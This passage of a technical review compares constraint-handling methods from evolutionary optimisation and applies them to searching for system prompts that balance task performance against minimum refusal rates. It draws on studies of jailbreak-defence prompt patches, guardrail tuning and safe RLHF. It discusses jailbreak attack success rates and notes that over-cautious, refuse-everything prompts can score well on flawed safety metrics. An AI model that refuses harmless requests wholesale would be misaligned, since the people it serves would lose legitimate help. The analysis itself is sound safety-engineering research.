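With a single fixed weight $\lambda$, Q1 scores $0.85 - 0.33\lambda$ and Q2 scores $0.60 - 0.25\lambda$, so Q1 scores higher when $\lambda$ is below $0.25/0.08 = 3.125$.

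Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, list a drawback for each of these. Rejection discards anything the failing candidates could have contributed. Static weights take time to tune. Good schedules are hard to find, and a poor one can leave the search at an infeasible solution or far from the best feasible one. Adaptive penalties add more settings, such as how many generations to wait between adjustments, and one variant evolves a separate population of penalty weights.

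### Comparing candidates without a weight

Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, removed the weight between the objective and the violation. The method compares candidates two at a time by three feasibility rules:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

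With one minimum refusal rate, this is the thresholded safety-first ordering from the previous section. The same ordering results from giving a feasible prompt a score of $T(p)$ and an infeasible one a score of $T_{\min} - v(p)$, where $T_{\min}$ is the lowest task score among the feasible prompts in the pool, or zero if there are none. Q1 then scores −0.33 and Q2 scores −0.25. Their task scores don't affect these values, which Deb justifies by noting that engineers don't bother to work out the cost of a beam that will break.

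With several limits, though, the third rule brings back a weight, because it requires adding the violations together. If an operator also caps over-refusal at 0.05, one prompt might miss the refusal minimum by 0.10 and the over-refusal cap by 0.02, while another misses them by 0.03 and 0.08. The totals are 0.12 and 0.11, so the second prompt wins. Dividing each violation by its own limit first, as Deb does in the beam problem, gives totals of about 0.51 and 1.63, so the first prompt wins. The scaling therefore determines how much over-refusal counts relative to missed refusals.

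Runarsson and Yao took another route in *Stochastic ranking for constrained evolutionary optimization* (2000). Their method puts the candidates in a list and sorts it with a random element:

1. Compare the first candidate with the second, the second with the third, and so on down the list.
2. If both are feasible, place the one with the better objective higher.
3. Otherwise, compare them by objective alone with probability $P_f$, and by violation alone the rest of the time.
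4. Repeat the sweep until one makes no swaps or there have been as many sweeps as candidates.

At $P_f = 0$ the ranking follows the feasibility rules, and at $P_f = 1$ the limits have no effect. At values in between, an unsafe prompt with a high task score can rise, but it has to win several comparisons to reach the top. If P1, P2 and P3 from the first section start in the order P2, P3, P1, with the one infeasible prompt last, P1 has to pass P3, then pass P2, then hold its place in the third sweep to finish first. It wins each comparison with probability $P_f$, so it finishes first with probability $P_f^3$, which is 3% at $P_f = 0.3$, 9% at 0.45 and 34% at 0.7.

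The epsilon-constrained method instead loosens the limit and tightens it again as the search goes on. Takahama and Sakai (2008), in *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, compare two candidates by objective if both violations are at most $\varepsilon$, or if the violations are equal. Otherwise the smaller violation wins. The tolerance shrinks on the schedule

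$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon(0)\left(1 - \frac{t}{T_c}\right)^{c} \quad \text{for } t < T_c, \qquad \varepsilon(t) = 0 \ \text{afterwards}.$$

Here $T_c$ is the round in which the tolerance reaches zero, and $c$ controls how quickly it falls at first. The starting value $\varepsilon(0)$ is the violation of the candidate one fifth of the way through the initial population, sorted from smallest violation to largest. Unlike the tolerance $\delta$ in the previous section, $\varepsilon$ is measured from the fixed limit, so pairwise comparisons can't produce a cycle within a round.

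A last family of methods keeps two populations. In the best-known version, which Kimbrough and colleagues described in 2008, feasible candidates compete on the objective and infeasible ones compete on how little they violate the limits. Each child's own test result determines which population it joins. Yuchi and Kim also divide the population by feasibility in *Ecology-inspired Evolutionary Algorithm using Feasibility-based Grouping for Constrained Optimization*. CRISP applies the idea to prompts.

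Applied to Q1 and Q2, the methods give these results:

| Method | Q1 leads | Q2 leads |
|---|---|---|
| Outright rejection | never | never |
| Static penalty | weight below 3.125 | weight above 3.125 |
| Dynamic penalty, $\lambda_t = t$ | rounds 1 to 3 | from round 4 |
| Feasibility rules | never | always |
| Stochastic ranking, random starting order | with probability $P_f$ | with probability $1 - P_f$ |
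| Epsilon comparison | tolerance of 0.33 or more | tolerance below 0.33 |
| Two populations | never | always, in the infeasible population |

Some algorithms switch methods as the population changes. *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang et al., 2007) uses one scheme while every candidate is infeasible, another while the population is mixed and a third once every candidate is feasible.

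### Too much penalty and too little

The previous section showed that a large enough weight on the shortfall is sufficient for choosing the right winner from a fixed list. Using the same weight to choose parents as well can harm the search, because it affects which candidates the search finds.

Deb showed this on the welded beam problem, using a genetic algorithm with a penalty on the squared violations. The algorithm ran from 50 different starting populations of 80, for 500 generations each. Thirteen of the 50 runs with a penalty weight of 1 never found a beam that met all the limits, after 40,080 evaluations each. Three of the 50 came within 10% of the lowest known cost. At higher weights, every run found a feasible beam, but the best beam in most runs exceeded the lowest known cost by over 50%.

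The runs with high weights failed because they converged too early. When nearly all the designs are infeasible, the first feasible one beats all the others, however expensive it is. The selection scheme Deb used gives the best design exactly two places among the parents. If crossover and mutation left the copies intact, one design could fill all 80 places in seven generations. By then the population would have lost the variety needed to find a cheaper beam.

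Researchers in the field call it under-penalization when the weight is so low that the objective determines every comparison, and over-penalization when it is so high that the violation does. Each pair of candidates that trades the objective against the violation has its own critical weight, such as 3.125 for Q1 and Q2. In a pool of Q1, Q2, P2 (0.74, 0.96) and P5 (0.84, 0.94), the critical weights run from about 0.03, for Q1 against P5, to 10, for P5 against P2. Only a weight between those values gives both scores some influence. The range changes as new candidates arrive, so a weight that balances the two scores in one round may over-penalize in the next.

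If an algorithm selects parents by rank, a penalty affects selection only through the order it produces. Runarsson and Yao's chapter *Constrained evolutionary optimization* concludes that choosing a penalty method amounts to choosing a selection scheme. Stochastic ranking therefore lets the user set the objective's influence directly through $P_f$, instead of searching for a penalty weight that gives the objective some influence.

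### Results on the standard problems

Deb tested the feasibility rules on nine problems, with 50 runs on each. On the welded beam, 28 runs came within 1% of the lowest known cost using the same number of evaluations as before, and with mutation and more evaluations all 50 came within 0.1%. Most of this improvement over the penalty can't be due to the rules alone. The successful runs also coded the dimensions as real numbers, whereas the penalty runs had used bit strings. They used niching too, which lets two feasible designs compete only if they are similar, so that different kinds of design survive. When Deb combined the rules with bit strings, no run came within 50% of the lowest known cost of 2.38, and the median cost was 8.90. With the same coding, the low penalty weight had brought three runs within 10%.

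Deb made a cleaner comparison on a two-variable problem where only about 0.7% of the search space was feasible, running the same real-number algorithm with two ranking methods. One was the feasibility rules. The other was an earlier method by Powell and Skolnick, which also places every feasible candidate above every infeasible one but ranks the infeasible ones by objective plus penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, the earlier method found no feasible solution in 11 of 50 runs, because those runs had settled on infeasible solutions with excellent objective values. With the feasibility rules, every run found a feasible solution, and 29 came within 1% of the optimum. The equivalent failure in prompt search would be a pool filled with descendants of Q1 that are all good at the tasks but unsafe.

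Runarsson and Yao tested stochastic ranking on 13 problems that became a standard set. Their abstract reports that a suitable ranking improved the search significantly without special operators for generating new candidates. Takahama and Sakai ran their 2005 method, a forerunner of the epsilon comparison, 30 times on each of these problems. It found the optimum in every run on five problems and came close in every run on three more. It was unreliable on one problem with many good local optima, where it tended to converge on one of those instead of the global optimum.

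Problem g13 from this set is also one of Deb's nine, so the published results allow a rough comparison across methods. It has five variables and three equality constraints, which are equations a solution must satisfy to within a small error.

| Method | Runs | Evaluations per run | Result on g13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility rules, with niching and mutation | 50 | 350,050 | 19 runs within 1% of the optimum |
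| Stochastic ranking | 30 | 350,000 | median run 5.7% above the optimum |
| Forerunner of the epsilon comparison | 30 | about 300,000 | 29 runs at the optimum |
| Epsilon comparison, shrinking tolerance | 25 | 200,000 | all runs at the optimum |

The epsilon comparison and its forerunner look best here, but each row uses a different search algorithm and the allowed error on the equations varied, so the table can't separate the effect of the comparison rule from that of the algorithm. Equality constraints also favor a shrinking tolerance. Takahama and Sakai write that many problems need no tolerance and that the tolerance schedule matters when the feasible region is tiny.

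Their 2008 experiments do isolate the effect of the schedule's speed. An automatic version shrinks the tolerance faster once most of the population is within it, and a setting from 0 to 6 controls how readily it does so. On a problem called g03, the fixed schedule needed about 90,000 evaluations on average to reach the optimum. A setting of 5 cut this to about 46,000 and still succeeded in all 25 runs. A setting of 6 failed in six runs, which Takahama and Sakai attribute to the tolerance shrinking before the search had found the right region. On the other three problems, 6 was the fastest setting and never failed. They recommend 5, but they chose it on the same four problems they used to show its benefits, so it may not suit other problems.

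*A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues, 2018) compares four methods using the same search algorithm, which avoids the biggest confound. The study used 14 problems that change during the run, with 1,000 evaluations between changes to the objective, and ran each method 30 times. No method was best overall. The feasibility rules and the epsilon comparison had the lowest average error, stochastic ranking needed the fewest evaluations when it succeeded, and a static penalty with a weight of 2.5 came close to the optimum most often.

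The average error depends on how infeasible candidates are scored. When a method's best candidate was infeasible, Ameca-Alducin and colleagues scored the worst candidate in the population instead, because the usual error measure had favoured methods that tolerate violations. On one problem, the feasibility rules then averaged an error of 0.22 and the penalty averaged 2.32. A method whose best candidate often slightly violates a constraint scores badly this way, even if its final result is good. This probably helps explain why the penalty had such large errors yet reached the optimum most often.

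Michalewicz and Schoenauer reached a similar conclusion in an older comparison, from 1996. According to Deb, they found that each method did well on some kinds of problem and badly on others, and they recommended a plain static penalty for its robustness. So the benchmarks support avoiding extreme weights, but not picking one method for every problem.

### Why a failing candidate can be a good parent

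The best feasible solution often lies on the boundary of the feasible region. In one of Deb's problems, all six constraints are exactly met at the optimum, so improving the objective further would break at least one. A search that keeps candidates on both sides of the boundary can approach such a point from either direction. Rahimi and colleagues give this as a reason to retain some infeasible candidates, and describe an algorithm that reserves a fixed share of the population for them. Takahama and Sakai similarly argue that heavy penalties produce feasible but mediocre solutions because they keep the search away from the boundary.

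The feasibility rules are weakest here. Huang and colleagues object that the first rule places any feasible candidate, however poor, above a slightly infeasible one with a much better objective. P4 and P5 are an extreme example. The rules rank P4 higher, although it does only 20% of the tasks and P5 does 84%. P5 would become the best feasible prompt in the pool if it refused just one more harmful request in a hundred. Any epsilon tolerance of 0.01 or more would put P5 first.

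This is likely to happen in practice, because an over-cautious prompt is the easiest kind of safe prompt to write. The first candidate to pass a minimum of 0.95 may therefore resemble P4, and a program that always rewrites its top candidate would build on it from then on. Reserving a place for prompts that fail the minimum would keep P5 in the search, but niching wouldn't, since it only protects feasible candidates from one another.

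Infeasible candidates can also link separate groups of good solutions. If every small change to a safe prompt makes it unsafe, a search that forbids unsafe parents can't reach a better safe prompt further away. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues suggest that candidates just outside the feasible region may also help when the constraints change, which would happen if an operator raised the minimum refusal rate or replaced the harmful requests during a search.

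These methods allow constraint violations only in the candidates they use as parents, not in the solution they return. The epsilon schedule reduces the allowed violation to zero for the last part of the search, and a two-population program returns a solution from its feasible population.

### How much carries over to prompts

Some of the findings above follow from the comparison rules alone, so they also apply to prompt search. If every candidate fails, rejecting failures leaves no parent, whether the candidates are beams or prompts, and the feasibility rules rank Q2 higher in both cases. The speeds and success rates may not carry over, because prompt search differs from the benchmarks in several ways that affect them.

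The most obvious difference is the number of evaluations. Stochastic ranking used 350,000 per run on most of its test problems, whereas CRISP tested at most 41 prompts, about 8,500 times fewer. In the 2008 experiments, the epsilon tolerance took up to 2,500 generations to reach zero, but 41 prompts allow only about 20 rounds at two prompts a round. With so few rounds, the tolerance may have to drop by several points at a time, and the search can fail when the tolerance drops too quickly, as it did at the fastest setting on g03. Adaptive weights have a similar problem because they need enough rounds to adjust.

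The benchmark functions also return the same value every time, so one evaluation is enough to tell whether a candidate is feasible, whereas a measured refusal rate is an estimate. On a test of 100 harmful requests, a prompt whose true rate is 0.94 will score 0.95 or more about 44% of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.96 will score below 0.95 about 21% of the time. The feasibility rules treat 0.95 as an exact cutoff, so near it they partly sort prompts by luck. A lucky prompt can stay at the top for the rest of the search if the program doesn't test it again.

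Noise also makes the methods behave more alike. Suppose the true refusal rates of Q1 and Q2 are 0.62 and 0.70 and the program tests each on its own 100 requests. Q1 will look safer than Q2 about 12% of the time, so the feasibility rules will sometimes keep Q1 by accident, much as stochastic ranking with a low $P_f$ does by design. Testing both prompts on the same requests would make this rarer. Near a rate of 0.95, the standard error on 100 requests is about 0.02, so there is little point in an epsilon schedule that makes finer distinctions than that.

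The way prompt search generates new prompts may matter more than either of these. In a genetic algorithm, mutation and crossover make random changes, and only selection steers the search toward better solutions. In prompt search, the model that rewrites a prompt can be shown that prompt's failures. Given the harmful requests that Q1 answered, it may identify that the prompt has lost its instruction about malware and restore it. That one edit could raise the refusal rate from 0.62 to above 0.95, while Q2, with its smaller shortfall, might need several unrelated repairs. On most of the numerical problems, a small violation usually means that a feasible point is nearby. A prompt's shortfall is a much less reliable guide to how many edits would make it safe, which weakens the case for always preferring the prompt with the smaller shortfall. If the program shows the rewriting model only the ordinary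 tasks, however, the model has no more guidance about refusals than random mutation does.

Feasible candidates are also easier to find in prompt search, at least when there is only one limit. Much of the difficulty in g03 and g13 comes from equations that almost no point satisfies. With a single minimum refusal rate, an instruction to refuse everything should pass, so a program can nearly always include one hand-written feasible candidate. Rejecting every infeasible candidate then never empties the pool, although the prompt that refuses everything is useless for any other purpose.

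A limit on over-refusal removes that shortcut. Suppose a prompt must lead the model to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests and at most 5% of harmless ones. Meeting both limits requires a $d'$ of about 3.3, in the signal-detection terms of the first section. If $d'$ stays at 2.4, as in that section's example, a prompt that reaches 95% on harmful requests will also refuse more than one harmless request in five. There may then be no prompt that meets both limits. In that case, rejecting every failing candidate would leave the search without a parent in every round, while methods that rank failing candidates would still return the one that comes closest.

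Prompt search may be able to reduce the number of task tests with a method from the older work. In the 2005 tests, Takahama and Sakai evaluated the constraints about 300,000 times per run on most problems but the objective only 13,000 to 130,000 times, because the constraints alone decided many comparisons. A prompt search program that uses the feasibility rules could likewise run the safety test first and skip the task test for any prompt that fails. With Q1 and Q2, it would skip both task tests and keep Q2, so the search would never show that Q1 does 85% of the tasks.

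## Experiments with fixed safety weights

An operator who uses a weighted penalty has to choose the weight, and in theory a small change in it can replace the winning prompt with a very different one, while a large change can have no effect. Experiments on real prompts have barely tested this. The three prompt searches described here all fix the trade-off between safety and usefulness in advance, but only one compares the prompts chosen at different weights in its main results. Researchers who train models have varied the weight more directly, although a penalty affects training differently from how it affects a choice among finished prompts. Dong and colleagues also ran fixed-weight searches as baselines for constraint-aware CAPO, covered in the next section.

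### Alternating between task and safety

Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Safest*, describe a program that improves prompts for one objective at a time:

1. Rewrite the starting prompt into 50 variants with the same meaning, and keep about 15.
2. Take one objective, such as safety. Show a language model the cases that each prompt got wrong, and have it write an improved version.
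3. Add the new prompts to the pool, filter it, and repeat step 2 until the best weighted score rises by no more than 0.01.
4. Do the same for the other objective, starting from the pool that the first one left.
5. Combine pairs of prompts, filter again, and rank the survivors by weighted score.

The filter keeps "locally optimal" prompts. A prompt is locally optimal on task score if no other prompt with a safety score within 0.00001 of its own has a better task score, and the same applies with the two scores swapped. The program tests safety on 60 harmful requests, so in practice two safety scores are that close only if they are identical. The filter would keep all four of the invented candidates P1 to P4, because their refusal rates all differ. It would also keep a prompt that is worse than P2 on both scores, as long as no other prompt matched either of its scores exactly. The filter therefore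 removes few prompts, and it doesn't use the user's weights.

The program uses the weights in steps 3 and 5. In step 3, they can end the search early. If safety has a weight of 0.05 and the task score stays the same, a 20-point gain in safety raises the weighted score by only 0.01, and the program stops optimizing for safety. In step 5, the weights determine which prompt ranks first.

Sinha and colleagues tested the weights by re-ranking the finished pool with all the weight on the task, with equal weights, and with all the weight on safety. A classifier judged GPT-3.5's replies to 150 harmful requests. The paper defines its weight as applying to safety, but the results make sense only if it applies to the task, so the labels here are the reverse of the paper's.

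In the sentence sentiment task, the same prompt won at all three settings. In the animal naming task, the winner changed only when safety had all the weight, which lowered the task score from 0.99 to 0.97 and raised the safety score from 0.993 to 1.000. The spelling task showed a clear conflict between the two scores. With all the weight on the task, the winning prompt scored 0.71 on the task and 0.44 on safety. With equal weights, the winning prompt scored 0.61 on the task and 0.933 on safety, and moving all the weight to safety changed nothing further.

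Three settings leave a lot of room between them. The paper also lists the five best spelling prompts at equal weights, which is enough to work out some of the missing switch points. One of the five is worse than another on safety and no better on the task, so it never wins. The other four and the task-only winner divide the range as follows, with the two weights adding up to 1:

| Task score | Safety score | Wins when the weight on safety is |
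|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.440 | below 0.05 |
| 0.69 | 0.800 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| 0.68 | 0.827 | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| 0.64 | 0.900 | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| 0.61 | 0.933 | above 0.48 |

Prompts whose scores the paper doesn't list might win in parts of this range, but the table still shows how much testing only weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 can miss. A safety weight of 0.1 would have raised the safety score from 0.44 to 0.80 and lowered the task score by two points. Equal weights are also close to a switch point. The winner's two scores add up to 1.543 and the runner-up's to 1.540, a difference smaller than the effect of one harmful request in 150.

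Another task, answering questions about the colours of objects, gives a real example of a prompt like P2. Three of its top five prompts score 0.903, 0.911 and 0.927 on the task and 0.980, 0.933 and 0.927 on safety. No weight selects the middle prompt, but a minimum safety score of 0.93 would. However, its safety score is higher than the third prompt's by only one reply, so a second test could easily reverse their order.

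The winning prompts' scores are probably a little too high. All six of the paper's top-five lists are ordered by combined score on the final test set, which suggests that the program ranked the prompts on the same data the paper used to report their performance.

### What the safety weight bought

Sinha and colleagues compared their program with four others that optimise task performance alone. One of these, PromptBreeder, did about as well on two of the three tasks. It matched the new program on sentiment, and on animals it scored 1.00 on the task and 0.96 on safety, compared with the new program's 0.99 and 0.993. On spelling, the new program scored 10 points lower on the task but 30 points higher on safety. A search on task scores alone can still produce a safe prompt, and the safety weight matters only when the pool of prompts contains a trade-off between task performance and safety.

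The safety score is also easier to raise than a refusal rate. It counts any harmless reply as safe, including a sentiment classifier's answer of "negative" to a request for bomb instructions. The instructions for the rewriting model recommend a detailed task description and strict rules about input and output formats. Some of the gain probably comes from keeping the prompted model to its narrow task, which would help less with a general chatbot. The study does not measure over-refusal.

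A second experiment compared three schedules for alternating between the objectives, at five weights from 0 to 1. The researchers reported the average weighted score of the whole pool for the animal task. For two of the schedules, the averages at the three middle weights fall exactly on a straight line between the averages at 0 and 1, as they would if the researchers had rescored a single pool. These averages reflect the weight's effect on the score but don't show which prompt would win. The schedule made a large difference to the pool's average safety score, which was 0.785 when the search worked on each objective until it stopped improving and 0.046 when it spent a single round on each.

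### Adding likelihoods instead of rates

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, searched for a short text to add after every user message. The aim was to resist jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. Their program keeps a population of texts, replaces words with synonyms, swaps sentences between texts and has a language model rewrite some of them. It scores each text $p$ by

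$$\alpha \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{jailbreak}, p) + \beta \log P(\text{helpful answer} \mid \text{harmless request}, p).$$

The first term measures how likely the model is to produce a particular refusal that the researchers collected in advance. The second does the same for a helpful answer. The program needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, but they let it compute a graded score from a single example.

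Each term adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, so a long answer can count for more than a short refusal even when the weights are equal ($\alpha = \beta$). Suppose a new text lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1. A 20-token refusal loses 2 points and a 200-token helpful answer loses 20, so the helpful answer has ten times the influence.

A weighted sum of logarithms can also select balanced prompts that a weighted sum of rates can't. The three prompts described earlier had task scores and refusal rates of (1.00, 0.10), (0.10, 1.00) and (0.54, 0.54), and no weight on the rates selected the third. If a program adds the logarithms of the rates with equal weights, it selects the third, which scores −1.23 while the others score −2.30. The sum of logarithms penalizes a very low score on either measure much more steeply than the sum of rates does.

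The main results are for one setting of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so they don't show how the chosen text depends on those values. With the same formula, the trade-off between safety and answer quality can differ greatly between models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the patch cut the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5% to 3.8%. The model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its answer to a reference answer, rose slightly from 81.4% to 83.0%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, attack success fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, but the win rate also fell, from 90.3% to 75.1%. When attackers could query the protected model while preparing their prompts, average attack success was 15.9% on Llama and 46.9% on Mistral, though the sets of attacks differed somewhat.

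The winning texts are odd. The one for Llama is a polite request for a thorough response and doesn't mention safety. The one for Mistral is an instruction to begin with "I'm sorry" if the query is about "defective components". Xiong and colleagues describe both as relevant to alignment, but the Mistral text looks more like a by-product of the score, which directly rewards making a stock refusal more likely.

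In their experiment with different starting texts, three runs on Llama produced patches with win rates of 83.0%, 74.6% and 70.7%. The headline result is the best of the three. Changing the starting text moved the win rate by as much as 12 points, so a five-point difference between single runs at two weights isn't enough to show that the weight caused it.

### A fixed score for prompts and filters

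Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, searched a much smaller space. The study combined four safety snippets, each of which could be in or out of Mistral-7B-Instruct's system prompt, with three settings of a filter that replaces harmful replies with a stock refusal. This gives 48 configurations. The search minimised

$$0.4\,M + 0.4\,J + 0.1\,B + 0.1\,L,$$

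where $M$ and $J$ are the success rates of malware requests and jailbreaks, $B$ is the share of harmless requests whose replies a classifier flagged as harmful, and $L$ is the response time. An off-the-shelf optimiser called Optuna found configurations about as good as the best from a full grid search, in roughly an eighth of the time.

Abdulkadir chose the weights by hand and didn't vary them, but published the grid results, so anyone can rescore the configurations with other weights. The table below covers 47 of the 48 configurations, with the two attack weights held at 0.4, response time left out and the weight on $B$ varied. All three winning configurations use the "mild" filter.

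| Snippets in the prompt | $M$ | $J$ | $B$ | Wins when the weight on $B$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on jailbreaks | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.30 | below 0.08 |
| Second on jailbreaks, second on malware | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Both on jailbreaks, second on malware | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.16 | above 0.20 |

The winning prompt depends on the weight, and the study's value of 0.1 is not far from a weight at which the winner changes. But the prompts that win on either side of such a change differ on malware by one request in 50, and differences that small are mostly noise.

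The weights are also a poor guide to how much each measure influenced the result, because a measure that barely varies has little influence even if the operator gives it a large weight. Jailbreak success ranged only from 0.88 to 1.00 across these configurations, so with a weight of 0.4 it could change the score by at most 0.048. The flagged share of harmless requests ranged from 0.16 to 0.54, so it could change the score by up to 0.038 with a weight of only 0.1.

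Two problems with the measurements matter more than the weights, because changing the weights wouldn't fix them. Abdulkadir treats $B$ as a proxy for over-refusal, but a polite refusal of a harmless question shouldn't be flagged as harmful. A prompt that made the model refuse everything could therefore do very well on $M$, $J$ and $B$. The jailbreak figures are also hard to trust. The mild filter replaces any reply that the classifier rates as at least 50% likely to be harmful, and the same classifier then evaluates the final reply. If the classifier still flags 90% of cases, the cause is probably the jailbreak request, which is also part of its input.

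### A high penalty during training

Training gives a weight much more to act on, because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program adjusts a model so that its replies score higher on a reward model, which predicts what people prefer. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, add a cost model that rates each reply from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. Their program maximises

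$$J_R - \lambda \max\{0,\; J_C - d\},$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ the average cost and $d$ the highest cost allowed. This is a shortfall penalty on the average cost.

The main runs fixed $\lambda$ at 20. In a separate test, Pandit and colleagues compared a fixed weight of 30 with a dynamic weight that moved between 3 and 10. With the dynamic weight, nearly half of the previously unsafe replies to jailbreaks fell within the safe region. With the weight of 30, every reply did, but many had low reward scores, including replies that were safe and could have been useful. The paper shows these results in scatter plots and uses its own reward and cost models to score the replies.

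The comparison changed the size of the weight as well as whether it was fixed or adaptive. A fixed weight of 6 might have left just as many unsafe replies, and an adaptive weight allowed to reach 30 might have removed them. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a much larger penalty made this model safer and less helpful.

The loss of helpfulness may come from the many small updates made during training, even though the penalty stops at the limit. Each update applies the full weight whenever a batch of replies exceeds the limit, even slightly. With a weight of 30, one such update could push the model well below the limit, and later updates might not recover the lost reward. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

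The paper's guarantee is also weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. Pandit and colleagues state that the average cost can exceed the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. Their proof assumes that the best safe policy has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be negative, as the theorem allows, the weight has to be twice as large. At $\lambda = 20$, the guarantee would then allow an excess of 0.1 even if rewards ranged only from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that they use a moderate weight without knowing $R_{\max}$.

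Another of their experiments tests the penalty separately from the cost model that supplies its input. They trained four models, one for each combination of penalty (their own or an adaptive multiplier) and cost model (their own or the one from Safe RLHF, an earlier method). Human evaluators then judged the models' replies to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests.

| Cost model | Rule | Safe replies | Safe and helpful replies |
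|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed shortfall penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | fixed shortfall penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Switching from the adaptive penalty to the fixed one raised safety by 10.5 points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. The gain was probably smaller with the old model because it mistook safe replies for unsafe ones. In a test on 1,000 labelled replies, it classified 422 of 466 safe replies as unsafe, while a version of the new model trained on the same data made that mistake 22 times. A penalty based on the old model therefore punishes a lot of harmless behaviour, and a larger weight punishes it more. The table has only one result for each combination of penalty and cost model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

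### One weight for every request

A fixed weight is also the same for every request. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, trained a small Llama model to make refusals likely on each harmful request and unlikely on each harmless one, while keeping its other behaviour close to the original model's. They compared three ways of enforcing these requirements. The first used a fixed penalty weight of 5 for both kinds of request. The second set limits on averages across requests and adjusted one multiplier for each limit during training. The third gave each training example its own multiplier, which rose while that example violated its limit.

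The fixed weight made refusals of harmless requests far less likely than the limit required, but left refusals of harmful requests too unlikely. On a separate set of requests, 71% of replies from the model trained with the fixed weight were harmless, compared with 96% for the model trained with individual multipliers. The fixed-weight model had also drifted much further from the original model. However, Hounie and colleagues tried only one fixed weight in the safety experiment and used it for both limits. Two different weights might have corrected the imbalance.

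With three successively stricter limits on the average, the model refused 40%, 70% and 100% of harmful requests, but its win rate against the original model fell from 49.6% to 44.2% and then 41.2%. With individual multipliers, it refused 99.8% and had a win rate of 45.0%, about four points higher than under the strictest limit on the average. Results under that limit varied a lot between runs.

The paper's experiment on search results is the one that properly sweeps the fixed weight. A model learned to rank short passages under the constraint that the relevant passage for each query outscore every irrelevant one by a set margin. The table shows the average violation of this constraint among the worst 5% of cases, and a measure of ranking quality that is 1 when the relevant passage always comes first.

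| Penalty weight | Average violation, worst 5% | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 224 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 236 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 177 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 112 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.62 |
| One per example | 1.5 | 0.74 |

In Hounie and colleagues' experiments, raising the fixed penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 reduced the worst violations tenfold, although they write that larger fixed penalties leave these violations largely unchanged. At a weight of 10, the worst violations were still 14 times as large as with individual multipliers, and the rankings were worse. Much of the effect was on cases that already met their conditions. The average case's margin rose from 74 points at a weight of 0.1 to 185 at a weight of 10. The weighted penalty had no cut-off, so training kept rewarding the model for larger margins on easy cases while it failed the hard ones.

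### From trained models to finished prompts

A shortfall penalty selects the same prompt from a list of finished prompts at every weight above the penalty's threshold. So the loss of helpfulness that Pandit and colleagues saw at a weight of 30 is no reason to avoid a high weight in the final choice.

It is more relevant to choosing parents, where Deb's high penalty weights also led to beams that met every limit but cost too much. However, the mechanisms differ: Deb's population lost its variety, which can also happen in a prompt search, while the trained model probably moved too far in one direction. That shift depends on the size of numerical updates, and prompt search doesn't make any.

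The weights don't transfer to other measures, because the weight of 30 in Pandit and colleagues' study is specific to the scales of their reward and cost models. If an ordinary penalty with a weight of 30 were applied to refusal rates and task scores, the search would accept a 30-point drop in task score to prevent one more harmful answer per hundred requests.

The problem with averages does carry over, because it comes from how the score adds up the cases. Suppose a test has five categories of harmful request, with 20 requests in each. One prompt makes the model refuse 19 in every category. Another makes it refuse everything in four categories but only 15 of the 20 requests about weapons. Both have a refusal rate of 0.95, so they receive the same safety penalty at any weight, and the one with the higher task score wins. To tell them apart, the program would have to score each category separately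 or use the lowest of the five rates. With only 20 requests in a category, each reply would change that category's rate by five percentage points.

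## Experiments with safety weights that adjust during search

An operator who doesn't know which penalty weights to use can set the limits and let the program adjust the weights. The program raises a weight while its leading prompt breaks the matching limit, and lowers it while the prompt meets that limit with room to spare. Researchers have trained models this way for years. Constraint-aware CAPO, which Dong and colleagues released in August 2026, appears to be the only program that adjusts weights this way during prompt search.

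### One round of constraint-aware CAPO

The program starts with one prompt and a weight of 1 on every limit. It then repeats these steps:

1. Measure each prompt in the pool on the ordinary tasks and on a separate workload for each limit. Compute its penalised score, $J(p) = T(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i [C_i(p) - \tau_i]$, where $C_i$ is a cost and $\tau_i$ its limit.
2. Draw parents at random, with better odds for higher scores.
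3. Have a critic model summarise each parent's failures, grouped by limit. Give the rewriting model the parent, this summary and the current weights, and ask for new versions.
4. Measure the new versions and add them to the pool.
5. Find the prompt $p^*$ with the highest $J$ and use its costs to update the weights.
6. Keep the prompts with the highest $J$, still under the old weights, for the next round.

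The update in step 5 is

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \min\{\lambda_{\max},\; \max\{0,\; \lambda_i + \beta\,[C_i(p^*) - \tau_i]\}\}.$$

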